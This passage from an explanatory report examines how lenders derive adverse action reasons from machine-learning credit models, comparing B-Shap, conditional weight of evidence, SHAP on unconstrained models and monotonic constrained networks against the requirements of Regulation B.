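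The researchers did not name the companies in their published results, so a lender cannot use the results to choose a product. They also had no correct answers to compare the tools with, so they could only rank them against each other and against the random and correlated features. The credit bureau that supplied the data required them to hide some feature names, so they could not test how lenders turn features into reason codes. A tool that passed every test could therefore still have led to an inaccurate letter.

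### What the law supports in B-Shap

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo developed one of the most fully documented procedures for producing reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. They call it B-Shap, short for Baseline Shapley. For a model with two features and a joint term,

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

the contribution of the first feature is

E₁ = b₁(x₁ − r₁) + ½ b₁₂(x₁ − r₁)(x₂ + r₂)

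where x is the refused applicant and r is the approved reference. In the lending model, Risk = 2D + L + 3DL, this gives high debt 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 points, as before. With more features, the procedure groups the correlated ones and selects the groups with the largest Shapley values.

Shanklin and colleagues asked which parts of this procedure the law supports. Their preference for a reference close to the approval line has some legal support, because the first example in the official commentary on Regulation B compares the applicant with people who just passed. An applicant who hopes to qualify also needs to know where they fell short. But the second example uses the average of all applicants, so the regulation does not require a reference near the line.

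The bank's own illustration shows how much this choice matters. The applicant missed approval by only 0.22 in log-odds but was 3.24 away from the reference. About 93 percent of the gap that the researchers divided among the features was therefore the difference between barely passing and having an excellent record. Credit inquiries were only the second reason, but they contributed more than four times the shortfall, so the applicant would probably have been approved with none.

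Nair and colleagues' method works with any reference, including the point on the approval line nearest to the applicant. They see two difficulties with using that point. The lender only estimates the line from data, and the reference would differ between applicants, which could be hard to explain to customers.

The law gives less guidance on joint effects. Dividing a joint effect among the features involved avoids counting it in full more than once. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that this justifies the ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap, and Regulation B does not define the term that way. A lender that uses B-Shap therefore needs its own justification for how it splits joint effects.

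### Conditional weight of evidence

Comparing a refused applicant with people near the approval line does not settle which reason comes first, because those people differ from each other. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov simulated credit records and compared refused applicants with two groups who had narrowly passed: a random sample and those most similar to the applicant. Switching between the groups changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refusals. Errors in the model mattered much less. With the reference group fixed, the trained model and the true formula gave the same leading reason 93 percent of the time.

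Their October 2026 paper proposes a measure that needs no approved applicant for comparison. Lenders have long used *weight of evidence* in scorecards to measure how much more common a characteristic is among people who default than among those who repay. It gives every applicant with the same characteristic the same value. *Conditional weight of evidence* takes the rest of the applicant's record into account:

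Wⱼ = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds of default given the record without feature j

Suppose an applicant's estimated chance of default is 10 percent based on the rest of their record, and 20 percent once the estimate includes how much of their available credit they use. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81. Credit use therefore adds 0.81 of adverse evidence for this applicant. It might add almost nothing for someone whose missed payments already showed the same financial trouble.

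To estimate the second term, the researchers trained a model without feature j to predict the full model's probabilities. The typical error in W was between 0.09 and 0.18, depending on the type of feature. Training this model on actual defaults instead gave larger errors, between 0.15 and 0.21. Both methods estimated W well where the evidence was strong. For instalment debt, however, the true values varied by only about 0.10, and even the better method's error was nearly that large.

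Conditional weight of evidence cannot replace an attribution in a refusal letter. Sudjianto and Burakov say that it is not an adverse action reason, because it measures what a feature reveals about default rather than what the feature contributed to the score. If two columns record the same missed payment, each has a conditional weight of zero because the other already contains the information. A letter based on those weights could omit the missed payment even if it was the principal reason for the refusal, which Regulation B forbids. Treating the two columns as one feature would solve this particular problem.

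A lender could still use the measure to look for reasons an attribution missed. For the applicant whose leading reason changed from delinquency to revolving credit, the true conditional weights were 2.01 and 1.05, so both were bad signs. When the applicant was compared with the random sample, revolving credit contributed −0.07, so a letter based on that comparison would not have mentioned it.

### SHAP on a complex model or a constrained model

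Some lenders build complex models and explain them with SHAP. Others restrict the model during training so that the reasons drawn from it make sense. Much of the debate over the two approaches comes from companies that sell one of them.

The online lender Upstart describes how it uses SHAP in a company statement, *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. Upstart says it adds up SHAP values within groups of similar features and ranks the groups. It then checks whether a phrase such as "balances too high" fits the applicant's actual balances. If missing information counted against an applicant, the letter cites a lack of information instead of implying that the information was bad. Upstart argues that AI models with more detailed data can allow more specific reasons than traditional models. The statement includes no test results.

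The credit bureau Equifax favours constrained models and has its own, a neural network called NeuroDecision. Its *monotonicity* constraint allows each feature to move the score in only one direction, so a larger overdue debt can never improve the score. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, a company paper by McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, compares this network with several alternatives.

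The first was a proxy, a logistic regression with the same 30 features. Its main reasons differed from the network's, in content or only in order, for 95 percent of consumers. For one consumer, the network's top reason was the number of debts in collection, while the proxy's was credit card utilisation, which was not among the network's top four. The proxy estimated default directly instead of imitating the network, so a better proxy might have come closer. Even so, the result supports FinRegLab's advice against proxies.

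The case against using SHAP on unconstrained models is weaker. McBurnett and colleagues found an unconstrained network that gave higher scores for larger overdue amounts, and a boosted-tree model that rewarded a consumer for loan payments that were high relative to income. They call the explanations nonsensical. But if a model does reward debt, an attribution is accurate when it shows this, and the fault is in the model. They also applied SHAP to the constrained network and judged those explanations logical. This evidence supports constraining the model more than it counts against SHAP.

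Monotonic constraints may reduce accuracy only slightly. On European loan data, the Gini coefficient, a measure of how well a model separates people who default from people who repay, was 0.421 for Equifax's network and 0.424 for the boosted trees. Nair and colleagues trained a constrained network that ranked applicants slightly better on test data than an unconstrained one, with an AUC of 0.797 against 0.787. However, researchers who favour constraints made both comparisons, and the second used simulated data. FinRegLab warns that a constraint could worsen predictions where risk is high at both extremes, as it can be for people with very little credit and people with a great deal.

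Nair and colleagues also object to tree models because the models' predictions jump. Two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a jump, and the researchers see no way to justify the different decisions to those applicants. They accept that the jumps may be small when a model combines many trees.

A monotonic model solves one problem with attributions, because the lender already knows whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The impossibility theorem applies to users who must work out that direction from the attribution.

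But the monotonicity constraint does not determine how to rank the reasons. The lending model already satisfies it, since neither high debt nor late payments ever lowers the risk. Yet a Shapley calculation gives high debt 3.5 points, while measuring the effect of removing it alone gives 5. Only a model without joint terms avoids the choice between these methods, so a lender with any other constrained model still needs an attribution method. Nair and colleagues applied one, B-Shap, to their constrained network.

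### What applicants and regulators can do with the reasons

FinRegLab identifies three policy purposes for notices: discouraging discrimination, helping applicants find errors and teaching them how to improve their credit. Attributions are best suited to finding errors, because applicants can check whether the entries that counted heavily against them are true without knowing exactly how much each one counted. However, the reasons must be specific enough to check, and splitting a joint effect between entries can keep a false one off the notice.

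Telling applicants how to improve requires more than an attribution. In tests by Blattner and colleagues, even the best tools rarely identified a few features that, if changed, would have reversed a refusal. Some principal reasons, such as a past bankruptcy, stay on a credit report for years whatever the applicant does. To give useful advice, the lender would have to rerun the model with realistic changes to the application.

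A requirement to give reasons discourages discrimination only if lenders know they will have to reveal their real ones. Shanklin and colleagues explain that it mainly deters lenders from using a protected characteristic directly. With an unfaithful attribution, a lender could refuse an applicant because of religion and cite something harmless. A faithful attribution would prevent that, but it might cite a neighbourhood without revealing that the neighbourhood is a close proxy for religion. An applicant could not discover this from a single letter, but a regulator or advocacy group that compared many letters might notice a pattern and investigate. Without the effects test, however, unequal outcomes alone may no longer be enough to show a violation of Regulation B.
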